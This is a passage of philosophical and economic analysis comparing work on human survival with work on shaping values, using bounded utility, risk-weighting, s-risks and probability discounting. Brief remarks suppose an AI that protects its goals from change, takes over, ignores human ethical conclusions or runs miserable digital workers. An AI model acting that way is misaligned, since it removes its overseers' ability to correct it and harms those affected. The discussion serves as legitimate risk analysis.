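The first factor is the same whatever humanity does, so it can't affect the ranking. The second is the original function with a halfway point of b + c instead of c. Value elsewhere therefore affects the ranking in the same way as raising the halfway point by b.

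For someone whose c is a quarter of a modest future, k* is 4.01 if humanity is alone. If there are 100 modest civilisations elsewhere, her halfway point is in effect 100.25, and k* falls to about 0.023. With a million of them, k* is 0.0126, the linear figure. If these civilisations exist, she should put project V first over a wide range of leverage, even though nobody on Earth will ever have contact with them.

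Beckstead and Thomas find this kind of dependence on remote places hard to accept. If we could greatly improve the lives of the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty, they argue, it would be implausible to call the gain trivial just because wonderful things had happened in distant galaxies long ago. A defender of bounded utility can answer that utilities only rank options, so helping the poor is still better than doing nothing if the utility of everything humanity could do shrinks by the same factor.

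Another of their cases is harder to answer because it concerns the ranking itself. One option creates some number of lives with a tiny probability. The other creates a trillion times as many, with a trillion times the probability, and is surely better. But suppose a distant galaxy contains enormous numbers of good lives in exactly the circumstances where the second option would succeed. In those circumstances, the universe would already be so close to the ceiling that the second option's lives would add almost no value, so the first option can rank higher.

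### If the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes

One can keep the ceiling low by applying it only to the difference humanity makes and ignoring what happens elsewhere. The ceiling must also be low enough for a civilisation to approach it with the resources within its reach, or the function is nearly linear again. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that, among bounded views, only some of this kind make it easy to reach a future with most of the achievable value, and even those must subtract bad things from good ones before applying the ceiling.

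The drawback is a conflict with stochastic dominance. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice in which a coin toss determines how good the world will be. In the version below, the best outcome is worth 21.

| Goodness of the world | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Suppose a coin toss decides the outcome of two options. Option A gives an even chance of 10 or 20, and option B an even chance of 10 or 21, so B stochastically dominates A. Compared with doing nothing, A adds 10 on either heads or tails, while B adds 21 on tails and nothing on heads. If someone's utility is x / (x + 10), where x is the difference she makes, A has a utility of 0.5 and B has an expected utility of about 0.34, so she chooses A even though B dominates it. She would still choose A if the 21 were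 a billion, because B's expected utility would stay below 0.5.

Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences can't come from benevolence alone, because someone who only wants the world to go well has no reason to care which side of the coin brings the better result. A defender could reply that she cares about human civilisation in particular and wants it to go well whatever happens elsewhere. That attachment is intelligible, but it differs from the impartial concern for everyone's good that leads many people to care about the distant future.

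Greaves and colleagues write mainly about individual donors who want their own gifts to do some good. Such a donor may prefer global health to preventing extinction if her gift has only a one in a trillion trillion chance of saving humanity, because she is averse to the risk of making no difference herself. They point out that someone who is risk-averse about how good the world is overall might well have more reason to prevent catastrophes.

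In the example with three futures, bounding the utility of the difference the donor herself makes reverses the order of the two projects. Let the best future again be worth 10,000 modest ones, and let c be a quarter of a modest future. If project S succeeds, it usually turns extinction into a modest future, a difference with a utility of 0.8. If project V succeeds, it turns a modest future into the best one, a difference of 9,999 modest futures with a utility of almost 1. The break-even leverage is now about 0.80 instead of 4.01, so V ranks first at equal leverage. Anyone who uses bounded utility to argue for survival work has to measure the difference from a universe without humanity's future, not from what would have happened without the donor's gift.

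Donors who each place a bound on the value of their own impact can also do worse together. In another case from the paper, two donors can each choose a safe project or a risky one. Suppose a safe project saves two lives but does harm equal to losing half a life. A risky project has an even chance of saving four lives or none, and if both donors choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed. If both apply x / (x + 2) to their own results, the safe project scores 0.43 and the risky one 0.33. Both therefore choose safe projects and together achieve the equivalent of three lives saved, although two risky projects would have been certain to save four. The few funders who pay for most work on AI could make the same mistake if each wanted its own grants to succeed.

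### Caution near the ceiling

Bounded utility also requires extreme caution once things are going very well. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a choice between two options whose outcomes depend on a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the first option brings 10¹⁰ years of happy life and the second brings 10⁸⁰. If it lands tails, the first brings an hour of misery and the second an hour and one second. If the utility of 10¹⁰ happy years is extremely close to the upper bound, the extra happy years can count for less than the extra second of misery, making the first option better. An aversion to gambling on small probabilities can't explain this, because heads and tails are equally likely.

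The same caution is easier to accept when the possible loss is extinction. A person who gives the modest future a utility of 0.8 must refuse a gamble with a 79% chance of the best future and a 21% chance of extinction, and many people would gladly do so. If a guaranteed future had a utility of 0.999, she would have to refuse any gamble with more than a 0.1% risk of extinction, which might still seem prudent. The problem is that, with the same utility function, she must also refuse to risk very small things, such as the one second, for enormous gains.

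A ceiling on utility can itself lead to betting on long shots. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, everyone in Utopia lives extremely well, and the records indicate that earlier generations did too, but historians can't quite rule out that someone forged them to hide a terrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true, while another would give the same benefit to only a few people, and only if the records are false.

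Suppose the total value of the world is 99c if the records of a good past are true, and near zero if they are forged and the past was terrible. A small benefit then adds 10,000 times as much utility if the records are forged. If the chance of forgery is one in a thousand, helping a fifth of the population in that unlikely case has higher expected utility than helping everyone in the likely one. Bounded utility prevents tiny chances of enormous value from dominating decisions, but it can favour helping in unlikely worlds that are bad enough for ordinary help to matter more.

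The choice of ceiling can also seem arbitrary. Expected utility theory doesn't fix c, and k* ranges from 4.01 down to 0.013 in the table of halfway points. One could try to settle c by asking people what chance of the best future they would accept in place of a guaranteed modest one, but nobody has practice making such choices. Economists can estimate a related ceiling from ordinary behaviour, because people regularly pay to reduce their own risk of death.

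### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) uses such evidence to ask how much risk of extinction is worth taking for faster growth. Standard estimates value a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. In Jones's first model, society decides how long to run advanced AI, which raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but adds a 1% chance of extinction each year it runs.

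C is consumption per person, with today's American average set to 1. Jones compares utility functions that fit the same evidence about the value of life but differ in γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer.

- If γ is 1, a year of life has a utility of 6 + ln C, which has no ceiling.
- If γ is 2, it has a utility of 7 − 1/C, so unlimited wealth would raise it only from 6 to 7.
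- If γ is 3, the formula is 6.5 − 1/(2C²), and the ceiling is 6.5.

Society should keep the AI running until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 10% more consumption then just balances a 1% chance of losing everything. With logarithmic utility, people reach that point when they are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If γ is 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, at a risk of 2%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never turn the AI on under any of the three utility functions.

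In a second model, society takes a single risk of extinction at the start. If it survives, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and AI may also halve the death rate. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
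| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

As with the halfway point, a ceiling makes little difference if it is high enough. In the top row, where γ is 1.01, utility is bounded, but the ceiling is 106 and today's life scores 6, so a 93% risk of extinction looks worth taking for infinite consumption. With a ceiling of 7, the highest risk society should accept is about 7%.

Later work reaches similar conclusions about spending on safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study scenarios in which AI takes over from humans. They find that a planner acting for humanity, with realistic risk aversion, would pay a great deal to reduce the chance of extinction and would often prefer not to build AI that can replace all human labour. That preference reverses only if utility is unbounded, and even then the planner would pay a large amount for safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We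 Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight.

These models compare survival with wealth, not with better values. They limit only how good a year of one person's life can be, not the number of years or people, so a lower death rate raises the acceptable risk a lot in the last column of the table. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years, and the extra years count in full. When Jones gives more weight to the future, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same. If AI halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, partly because the model fixes birth rates, so the population grows faster.

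Jones also gives a simpler case in which the number of births is constant and there is no discounting, so doubling life expectancy doubles the population. A utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve this. By the same arithmetic, a future with 10,000 times as many people would justify a risk of up to 99.99%, however low the ceiling on each life. Evidence about what people pay for their own safety can therefore support a low ceiling on the benefits of wealth, but not a ceiling on the number of good lives. On the linear view, that number accounts for most of the best future's advantage.

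## Futures worse than extinction

In the example with three futures, no future is worse than extinction, so project S can only do good. But if humanity or its AI systems filled galaxies with misery, an empty universe would be better. Preventing extinction makes that miserable future slightly more likely, along with all the good ones.

### How vast suffering could arise

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* defines s-risks as risks of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. Such suffering could happen without anyone intending it. People kill about 70 billion land animals a year for meat, though nobody set up factory farms to cause pain. Similarly, if digital minds can suffer, an AI system that valued output but not the welfare of the minds producing it might run vast numbers of miserable digital workers. A system powerful enough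 to defeat its rivals would have reason to protect its goals from change, so carelessly chosen values could last.

Other suffering could be deliberate. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay about fanaticism in the sense of political and religious zealotry, argues that the worst futures may come from AI that faithfully obeys cruel people. A survey for the essay asked people in six countries whether, if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11% to 14% of respondents agreed and also said, in separate answers, that the worst people should suffer unbearable pain forever and that at least 1% of humanity deserves it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19% to 25% gave all three answers. These results cover only the 1,084 of 3,082 participants who met the inclusion criteria, and answers to an abstract online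 question are weak evidence of what anyone would do with real power.

Conflict could also lead to a future worse than extinction. Zealots often treat their aims as beyond compromise, and their enemies tend to believe their threats more than their promises, so bargaining fails more easily. A war between powers with superintelligent AI could cause far more suffering than any past war. Even without winning, a zealous regime that controlled just 1% of the reachable universe might keep it indefinitely and do as it liked there, if territory in space is easier to defend than to attack.

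Some value-shaping work makes these futures less likely. Developers can train AI systems to refuse cruel orders, or look for designs less prone to destructive conflict. Preventing coups helps keep powerful AI away from people who would use it to punish their enemies. Alignment alone doesn't prevent these futures, because a sadist could use a perfectly obedient system. It also isn't strictly necessary, since a system with the wrong goals might be able to achieve them without causing suffering.

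### Adding a fourth outcome

Let q be the chance that a surviving world ends in vast suffering. The good futures share the remaining probability in their original ratio of 79 to 1. With the modest future at u = 0.8, the good futures have an average utility of 0.8025. If the worst future has a utility of −W, the expected utility of surviving is

(1 − q) × 0.8025 − q × W,

which is negative when q is greater than 0.8025 / (0.8025 + W).

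Moorhouse and MacAskill give the worst future a utility of −1 if utility has both a ceiling and a floor, and −10,000 if it has only a ceiling. Survival has negative expected value only if q, the probability of the worst future given survival, is above about 45% with a floor or about 0.008% without one. On the linear view, they again use −1 for the worst future but value the modest future at 0.0001. The threshold is then about 1.2%, because only one good future in 80 is worth much.

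Project S lowers the probability of extinction by d, so it changes expected utility by d times the expected utility of surviving. If W is 10,000 and q is one in 10,000, cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points lowers expected utility by about 0.0002, instead of raising it by 0.0008 as before.

Project V moves probability from the modest future to the best one, so it doesn't affect q. A second value-shaping project, P, moves probability from the worst future to the modest one. Each unit of probability it moves is worth 0.8 + W, or about 10,000 when W is 10,000, but there may be very little probability to move.

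The formula assumes that a rescued world is no more likely than any other to end in misery. If worlds that need rescuing are badly run, as MacAskill suspects, their q is higher and project S looks worse. Preventing an AI takeover may differ from preventing extinction, because the AI might have caused vast suffering. In that case, work against takeover lowers the probability of the worst future.

### Combining goods and bads

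A large future will probably contain both happiness and misery. A bounded view can combine them jointly, by subtracting the bads from the goods and applying the bounded function to the result, or separately, by applying the function to each and then subtracting.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to one with 5 units of good and no bad. The table uses the function x / (x + 1) for both goods and bads.

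| Method | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
| Separate | 10/11 − 1/2 ≈ 0.41 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |

The joint method ranks the larger, flawed future above the smaller, flawless one, and the separate method reverses that ranking. Under the separate method, the first unit of bad lowers the total value a lot because the function is steepest near zero, while the last few units of good add little because the function is already close to its ceiling.

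The separate method is extremely sensitive to small amounts of misery. Suppose a civilisation settles all 10²² star systems within reach and uses all of them well except one, which it fills with suffering. The goods score almost 1. If one good star system scores 0.8, and the function treats bads symmetrically, the bad star system scores −0.8. The whole future is worth about 0.2, much less than the 0.8 for a modest civilisation around a single star. By this method, Project V would do harm if it turned modest futures into grand ones with even one such bad star system.

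With the joint method, the flawed galactic civilisation still scores almost 1. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this method has a problem too. Suppose a million galaxies are full of misery, and just enough others are full of happiness to cancel it out. The total is zero, as with extinction. Adding one happy civilisation around one more star raises the utility to 0.8, so this tiny change makes a universe with a million miserable galaxies count as a very good future. They think the separate method is more natural.

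### A ceiling without a floor

If utility has a floor, extinction is much less likely to rank as the better option. But a floor is hard to defend. Suppose a world already contains so much misery that its utility is close to the floor. Under the separate method, a small amount of happiness would justify adding any amount of misery. Under the joint method, it could be right to take a coin flip between vastly more misery and just enough happiness to balance the existing misery.

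A floor on utility also leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call negative timidity, which means accepting vastly more suffering to make it slightly less likely. Suppose the disutility of x years of agony is x / (x + 100). A 50.1% chance of a million years then counts as worse than a 50% chance of a trillion years, because the disutility of a million years is already close to its maximum of 1. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against negative timidity.

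Someone persuaded by these cases might keep the upper bound on value but drop the lower one, and so reject positive fanaticism but accept negative fanaticism. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that such views may favour extinction, since a very small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one. They allow an exception if aliens would settle this part of space if humans died out, and would be more likely than humans to fill it with misery.

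Negative fanaticism could make it impossible for safety evidence to justify switching on an AI system. Suppose engineers somehow established that a new AI had a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing the worst future and would otherwise guarantee the modest one. If W is 10,000, she would switch it on. But if one star system full of misery has a utility of −1, and misery simply adds up, 10²² of them have a utility of −10²². She would then prefer extinction to switching the AI on unless the chance were below about 8 in 10²³, which no test could show.

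A compromise is to put the floor far below zero. With a floor of −100, survival has positive expected value if q is below about 0.8%. The objections to a floor then apply only to worlds much worse than those that first made it look implausible. So the bounded-utility case for survival needs either a floor or confidence that q is very small.

### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted utility leaves the utilities as they are and changes how much each outcome counts. The outcomes of a prospect are ranked from worst to best, and the calculation starts with the utility of the worst. It then adds the increase in utility at each step up to the next outcome, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting that outcome or a better one. The function r rises from 0 to 1 as p does. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p^1.5, an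 even chance of seeing 100 new species of bird or none is worth about as much as seeing 35 for certain, since 0.5^1.5 is about 0.35.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) applies this theory to a model with four futures. One unit of utility is a year of extraordinarily happy life.

| Future | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |
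| Middling | about 99% | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1% | 10⁴ |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |

A donation that cuts the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 raises the other three probabilities in proportion. It adds about a billion units of expected utility, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. But if r(p) = p^1.5, the happy future has a weight of about 3 in 100 million and the miserable one about 15 in 100 million, so the donation does more harm than good. By this standard, a moderately cautious total utilitarian should give to a charity that works towards a peaceful end to humanity. Pettigrew expects many readers to take this as a reason to reject the utilitarian's values, but he doesn't say whether they should.

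His result holds whatever the initial probability of extinction, but it depends on how likely and how valuable the good futures are. In his model, most of the expected value of survival comes from a future with a probability of one in 100,000, and risk weighting discounts unlikely good outcomes the most. In the main example, where the modest future is worth 0.8 and the worst −1, using p^1.5 lowers the break-even q only from about 45% to 40%. On the linear view, the same weighting lowers it from 1.2% to about 0.13%. Risk weighting therefore weakens the case for survival work mainly for people who value survival because it might lead to a rare, extremely good future.

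Pettigrew also argues that people who aren't cautious should choose as if they were. He imagines eight climbers roped together, with bad weather coming. Five would risk serious injury to reach the summit and three would turn back. The leader can't consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because decisions that could harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Buchak goes further, arguing that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should use the most cautious one that is reasonable. That might mean giving the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much weight as the better half.

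In *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) replies that respecting people's caution means looking at each person's own prospects rather than applying an average degree of caution to total welfare. Two people can both prefer one policy for themselves even though total welfare is the same under either policy whatever happens. A rule based on total welfare is then indifferent between the policies, although choosing the other one would disregard what both people want. Looking at each person's prospects doesn't help with extinction, however, because most of the people concerned may never exist, and Mogensen argues that someone has no level of welfare in outcomes where they don't exist.

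Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the climbing case more simply, as a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. They add that our choices affect which attitudes to risk future people will have. Suppose parents can have a child now or a different child later. The first would face a gamble between a very happy and a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life, but would grow up to love risk. If the parents defer to the risk attitude of the child they actually have, either choice will turn out to be wrong.

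Their most important objection holds however cautious one is. If the aim is to make the miserable future less likely, it is better to shift its probability to good futures than to extinction. In the example, that means funding project P. They also doubt that anyone could bring about a peaceful extinction. The founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement admits that it would need everyone's compliance and no accidents. More realistic methods, such as engineered weapons or reckless AI development, could leave survivors in a miserable world and so raise q. These objections don't show that a cautious person should fund project S, but they remove most of the practical case for hastening extinction.

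### Ranking the three aims

Suppose S cuts extinction risk from 20% to 19.9%, a relative reduction of 0.5%, and P cuts the probability of the worst future by the same proportion. As before, V moves 0.05 percentage points of probability from the modest future to the best one. The table gives each project's approximate gain in expected utility, in millionths.

| Modest future | Worst future | q | S: survive | V: reach the best | P: prevent the worst |
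|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1 | 1% | 780 | 100 | 72 |
| 0.8 | −1 | 10% | 620 | 100 | 720 |
| 0.8 | −10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 700 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.8 | −10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −200 | 100 | 4,000 |
| 0.0001 | −1 | 0.1% | 12 | 500 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | −1 | 1% | 2 | 500 | 40 |

The six rows rank the projects in all six possible orders. A tenfold change in q moves survival from first place to last in the rows where the worst future is valued at −10,000. The ranking also depends on leverage, since P might remove a much larger or smaller share of its target than S does for the same money.

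The Center on Long-Term Risk considers the worst forms of vast suffering much less likely than extinction. But few people work on preventing them, and averting the worst cases may be easier than solving alignment completely or bringing about a utopia. People might be able to prevent such a disaster by removing one condition it depends on, whereas a utopia needs many things to go right together.

One argument for putting survival first anyway is that survivors can study ethics further before deciding how much weight suffering deserves. This works only if people still control what happens by then. Once settlers have spread far apart, they may be unable to coordinate against cruelty in a distant settlement, and an AI that had taken over might ignore people's conclusions about ethics.

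MacAskill tentatively puts reaching very good futures ahead of preventing very bad ones. He weights bad outcomes about 4 to 10 times as heavily as comparable good ones, but he expects people to create bad outcomes less often than they miss chances to create good ones. He also notes that many people who focus on vast suffering have concluded they can't tell which actions would reduce it. In the example, with the worst future at −10 on the linear view, project P overtakes V when q, the chance of vast suffering, is above about 1.25%, so his ranking would hold at 1% but not at 2%.

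## Ignoring small probabilities and discounting the future

If utility has no floor, a one-in-10,000 chance that a surviving world ends in vast suffering can make survival work harmful. One reply is that a chance so small shouldn't count. Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, suggested this in 1714 in response to the St. Petersburg game. If people ignore every chance below one in 10,000, only games of up to 13 flips count, and a ticket is worth about $13.

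Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) discusses modern defenses of the idea. The philosopher Bradley Monton thinks rational people must ignore small enough chances, while Nicholas Smith argues only that they may. Nobody has found a principled threshold. Buffon chose one in 10,000 because it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk sensible people don't worry about. Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37. Monton's threshold is about one in two quadrillion, roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row, but he lets other people choose their own. Kosonen notes that this freedom suits private decisions better than ethics, where the question is which option is actually better.

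### Unlikely outcomes

The simplest rule removes every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100%, and compares expected values. With Buffon's threshold, this rule changes nothing in the example with three futures, because even the best future has a 1% chance, which is above the threshold.

But the result depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. If the 20% risk of extinction is spread evenly over a century, the chance of extinction in any particular hour is less than one in four million. Someone who listed each hour separately would ignore extinction altogether. Treating equally good outcomes as one doesn't help, because extinction a day later differs slightly in value. Beckstead and Thomas add the case of a person who will get a random amount of happy life between zero and one year. Every exact length has a probability of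 zero, so the rule leaves nothing to average.

The rule can also favour an option that is sometimes worse and never better. In a case from Kosonen, the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years, and humanity must choose between two space programmes that might extend its future.

| Event | Chance | Survival with programme 1 (billion years) | Survival with programme 2 (billion years) |
|---|---|---|---|
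| 1 | 3% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1% | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1% | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 95% | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the threshold is just above 2%. Programme 1 has a 2% chance of five billion years, which the rule removes, and its remaining outcomes average 1.03 billion. Programme 2 has a 1% chance of five billion years, which the rule also removes, but its 4% chance of two billion years counts, so its remaining outcomes average 1.04 billion. The rule therefore ranks programme 2 first, although programme 1 does better in event 2 and equally well in the others. Using the removed outcomes to break ties wouldn't change this ranking, because the programmes aren't tied.

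Projects that push an outcome's probability over the threshold get too much credit. If a project raised the chance of the best future from 0.0099% to 0.01%, under Buffon's threshold it would get credit for the whole 0.01%, a hundred times its real effect.

### Unlikely differences

Another rule compares what would happen with and without each project, and ignores any state of the world in which the project makes a difference if that state is improbable enough. This fits the common thought that one person's donation won't decide whether humanity survives.

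Using a deliberately low estimate of the danger from AI, Kosonen calculates that $10,000 spent on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe this century by one in 10 billion. The same sum lowers the risk of extinction by one in 50 trillion if spent on pandemic prevention, and by one in 33,000 trillion if spent on asteroid detection. At Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, all three reductions are small enough to ignore, and the donor should buy malaria nets, which would save about two and a half lives. At Monton's threshold, only the reduction from asteroid detection is small enough to ignore.

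Buffon's threshold also doesn't help a small donor choose between projects S and V. Paying a thousandth of the cost of project S gives her a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction. Paying a thousandth of the cost of project V gives her a one-in-two-million chance of bringing about the best future, if k is one half. The threshold sets both chances to zero. If she breaks the tie by ordinary expected utility, she gets the same ranking as without the rule.

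The effect of Buffon's threshold also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A donor who pays for the whole of project S has a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing extinction. This includes a one-in-80,000 chance of replacing extinction with the best future, which accounts for nearly all the project's value on the linear view. The threshold removes that smaller chance if it counts as a separate state from other ways of preventing extinction. If they all count as a single state, the threshold removes none of them, and project S is worth over a hundred times as much.

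In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) lists further problems with excluding unlikely states. Someone who excludes them is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a small risk of a bad outcome and the same risk of a far worse one. An engineer who followed Buffon would see no benefit in cutting the chance of a reactor meltdown from one in 20,000 to one in 20 million.

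Comparing options two at a time can also produce circular preferences. In another of Kosonen's cases, a machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and the rule ignores states with a probability below 2%.

| Number drawn | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 |
| 3 to 100 | $0 | $10 | $1 |

Between A and B, the numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2%, so A is worth $20 and wins. Between B and C, C pays more than B only on the number 1, which the rule ignores, so B wins. Between A and C, the numbers 1 and 2 form separate 1% states because they lead to different pairs of prizes. The rule ignores both, so C wins by a dollar.

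Comparing all three options at once avoids this circle and makes B the best. But if C becomes unavailable, A becomes better than B, even though nobody was going to choose C. Comparing each option only with doing nothing removes this oddity but brings back the mistake about the space programmes.

### Cutting off the tails

Beckstead and Thomas formulate a more defensible rule, tail discounting, though they don't accept it either. The rule orders a prospect's outcomes from worst to best, drops a fixed share of the probability from each end, and averages the rest, using the dropped parts only to break ties. Describing outcomes more finely doesn't change their order, so it doesn't affect the result, and the rule ranks the space programmes correctly.

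Suppose the rule drops 0.01% of the probability from each end. Extinction has a 20% probability, so nearly all of it remains and project S keeps its full value. Project V also keeps its full value, as long as the best future has a 1% chance. The break-even leverage is still 0.0126 on the linear view, so the rule does not stop grand futures from dominating the choice.

The result changes if the best future has only a 0.005% chance. Without the cut, project V would rank first on the linear view whenever k was above about 0.00016. With the cut, V adds no value until it doubles the chance of the best future to 0.01%. If project S lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, k must be above 0.05 for V to rank first. If both projects are a tenth of that size, k must be above 0.5. Under ordinary expected utility, scaling both projects equally doesn't change their ranking, but here it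 can reverse it.

Ignoring small probabilities can also leave vast suffering out of the calculation. If the worst future has a utility of −10,000 and one surviving world in 10,000 ends that way, the overall chance of that future is 0.008%. If we ignore that chance, project S adds about 800 millionths to expected utility instead of subtracting 200, and project P, which prevents the worst future, adds nothing.

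The rule ignores extreme outcomes, which are not always the unlikely ones. Kosonen points out that even a very improbable extinction would still count if better and worse futures were both likely enough, because extinction would then lie in the middle of the range. If the rule excludes space settlement and digital minds, survival work can still do well. On her figures, spending $10,000 on AI safety beats spending it on malaria nets if the expected number of future lives is above 25 billion. A population of 11 billion with 80-year lifespans would reach that number in about 180 years. The rule could weaken the case for value-shaping work more, since most of that work's advantage on the linear view comes from the size of the best future.

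The main objection to tail discounting is that it violates Independence, because mixing two options with the same third one can reverse their ranking. Suppose the rule ignores the best 1% and the worst 1% of outcomes, measured by probability. Someone who follows it would rather have nothing than a coin flip between winning $1 and losing $1 million. Suppose also that there is only a 2% chance she will face this choice, and otherwise she gets $1. If she plans to accept the flip, she has a 99% chance of $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. The rule ignores the loss, so this plan is worth $1, which is more than the roughly 99 cents she would get from a plan to refuse.

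She therefore wants to accept the flip, but she knows that she will refuse it if the choice arises. So she will pay up to about a cent to have someone take the choice away and commit her to the flip, which she could have accepted for free. Kosonen (2024) argues in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that people who discount small probabilities can be exploited in this way. The discounter could save the cent by resolving at the start to accept the flip, but she would then have to risk a million dollars on a coin when her own rule tells her not to.

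### Comparing percentiles

Tail discounting does not discount small changes in the probability of likely outcomes, such as a cut in the risk of extinction from 20% to 19.9%. Tarsney describes quantile discounting, which does. It compares two prospects percentile by percentile and ranks one first if it is better over a wide enough range of percentiles and worse over a narrow enough range, however large the differences are.

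Compared with doing nothing, project S improves about 0.1% of the range, and project V improves 0.05% if k is one half. A gift certain to help one person, whatever else happened, would improve all of it. If the rule ignores advantages covering less than 0.2% of the range, the gift ranks above both projects.

The rule can also rank project S against project V. S gives the better result over 0.1% of the range, and V over slightly less than 0.05%. If the rule ignores advantages narrower than 0.05% and counts those wider than 0.09%, S ranks first even if the best future is 10²² times as good as the modest one. If both cut-offs are 0.2%, the rule doesn't rank the two projects.

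Quantile discounting satisfies General Anti-Fanaticism, so it leads to the circular preferences described earlier. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities leads to either circular preferences or verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to avoid, even if the threshold varies with the context.

### One person's chance or everyone's

A donor whose $10,000 has a one-in-10-billion chance of preventing catastrophe gives alongside other donors. On Kosonen's figures, $1 billion, about what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI grants in 2026, would lower the risk by one in 100,000. That reduction is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. It assumes that the risk from AI is 0.1%. If the risk is 5%, the median answer in a survey of AI experts that she cites, the same proportional cut would lower it by one in 2,000, which is above both thresholds.

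Judging each person's chance of success separately can be disastrous for a group. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that many defence stations could try to deflect, each at a small sacrifice. Suppose there are 100,000 stations, each with an independent one-in-20,000 chance of success. If they all fire, the chance of saving the Earth is over 99%. But a crew that ignores chances below one in 10,000 won't fire, and if every crew reasons this way, the asteroid hits.

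Tail discounting can have the same effect on project V. Suppose the best future has a chance of 0.005% and ten donors could each add 0.002 percentage points. Each donor alone would raise it only to 0.007%, which is below the cutoff, so none sees a reason to give. Together they would raise it to 0.025%, which is above the cutoff.

Everyday precautions raise the same difficulty. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, observes that views which undermine the case for long-term projects also tend to undermine the case for fastening a seatbelt, voting or building safer reactors. Monton and Smith respond that a person should evaluate similar choices together. A seatbelt is very unlikely to matter on one trip, but much more likely to matter over a lifetime of driving. Zhao goes further in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, arguing that all but the most risk-averse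 people would want the whole series of choices to maximise expected value, and that this should guide each choice.

Pooling chances across people helps only if their attempts can succeed separately. If a million people pay the same mugger, their combined chance of a reward is no better than one person's, because either he has magical powers or he doesn't. Value-shaping work might be partly like this. If nothing done this century can affect later civilisations' values, every attempt will fail, so the combined chance of success can't exceed the chance that lasting influence is possible. Survival work has a similar limit if alignment might be hopeless however much people spend on it.

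It is also unclear who belongs to the group. If it includes everyone who ever faces a similar choice, hardly any chance will be small enough to ignore. If it includes only the donor's colleagues, those colleagues and everyone else may still fail together. What a donor should do will also depend on how many strangers, perhaps on other planets, face the same decision.

Kosonen concludes that the case for protecting the far future survives even if we ignore small probabilities. If people should consider their chances together, the combined probability is too large to ignore. If they shouldn't, ignoring small probabilities leads to disasters like the asteroid, which makes it implausible. The second half of this argument won't persuade someone who thinks a sound rule for individuals can have bad results for a group. But the few funders who pay for most AI work each make many grants, so they have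 little excuse for judging every grant in isolation.

### Discounting by time

Some people would limit the influence of the far future more directly through pure time preference, which means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. This is separate from discounting a benefit because humanity might not be around to enjoy it, or because people might be richer by then and need it less.

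If each year counts for 1% less than the one before, an endless, constant stream of value is worth only about 100 times its first year. Cutting the risk of imminent extinction by 0.1 percentage points is then worth as much as all the good in the world over a tenth of a year. With eight billion people alive, that is 800 million years of life, so survival work remains valuable. But preventing a catastrophe 300 years from now is worth only a twentieth as much as preventing the same one today.

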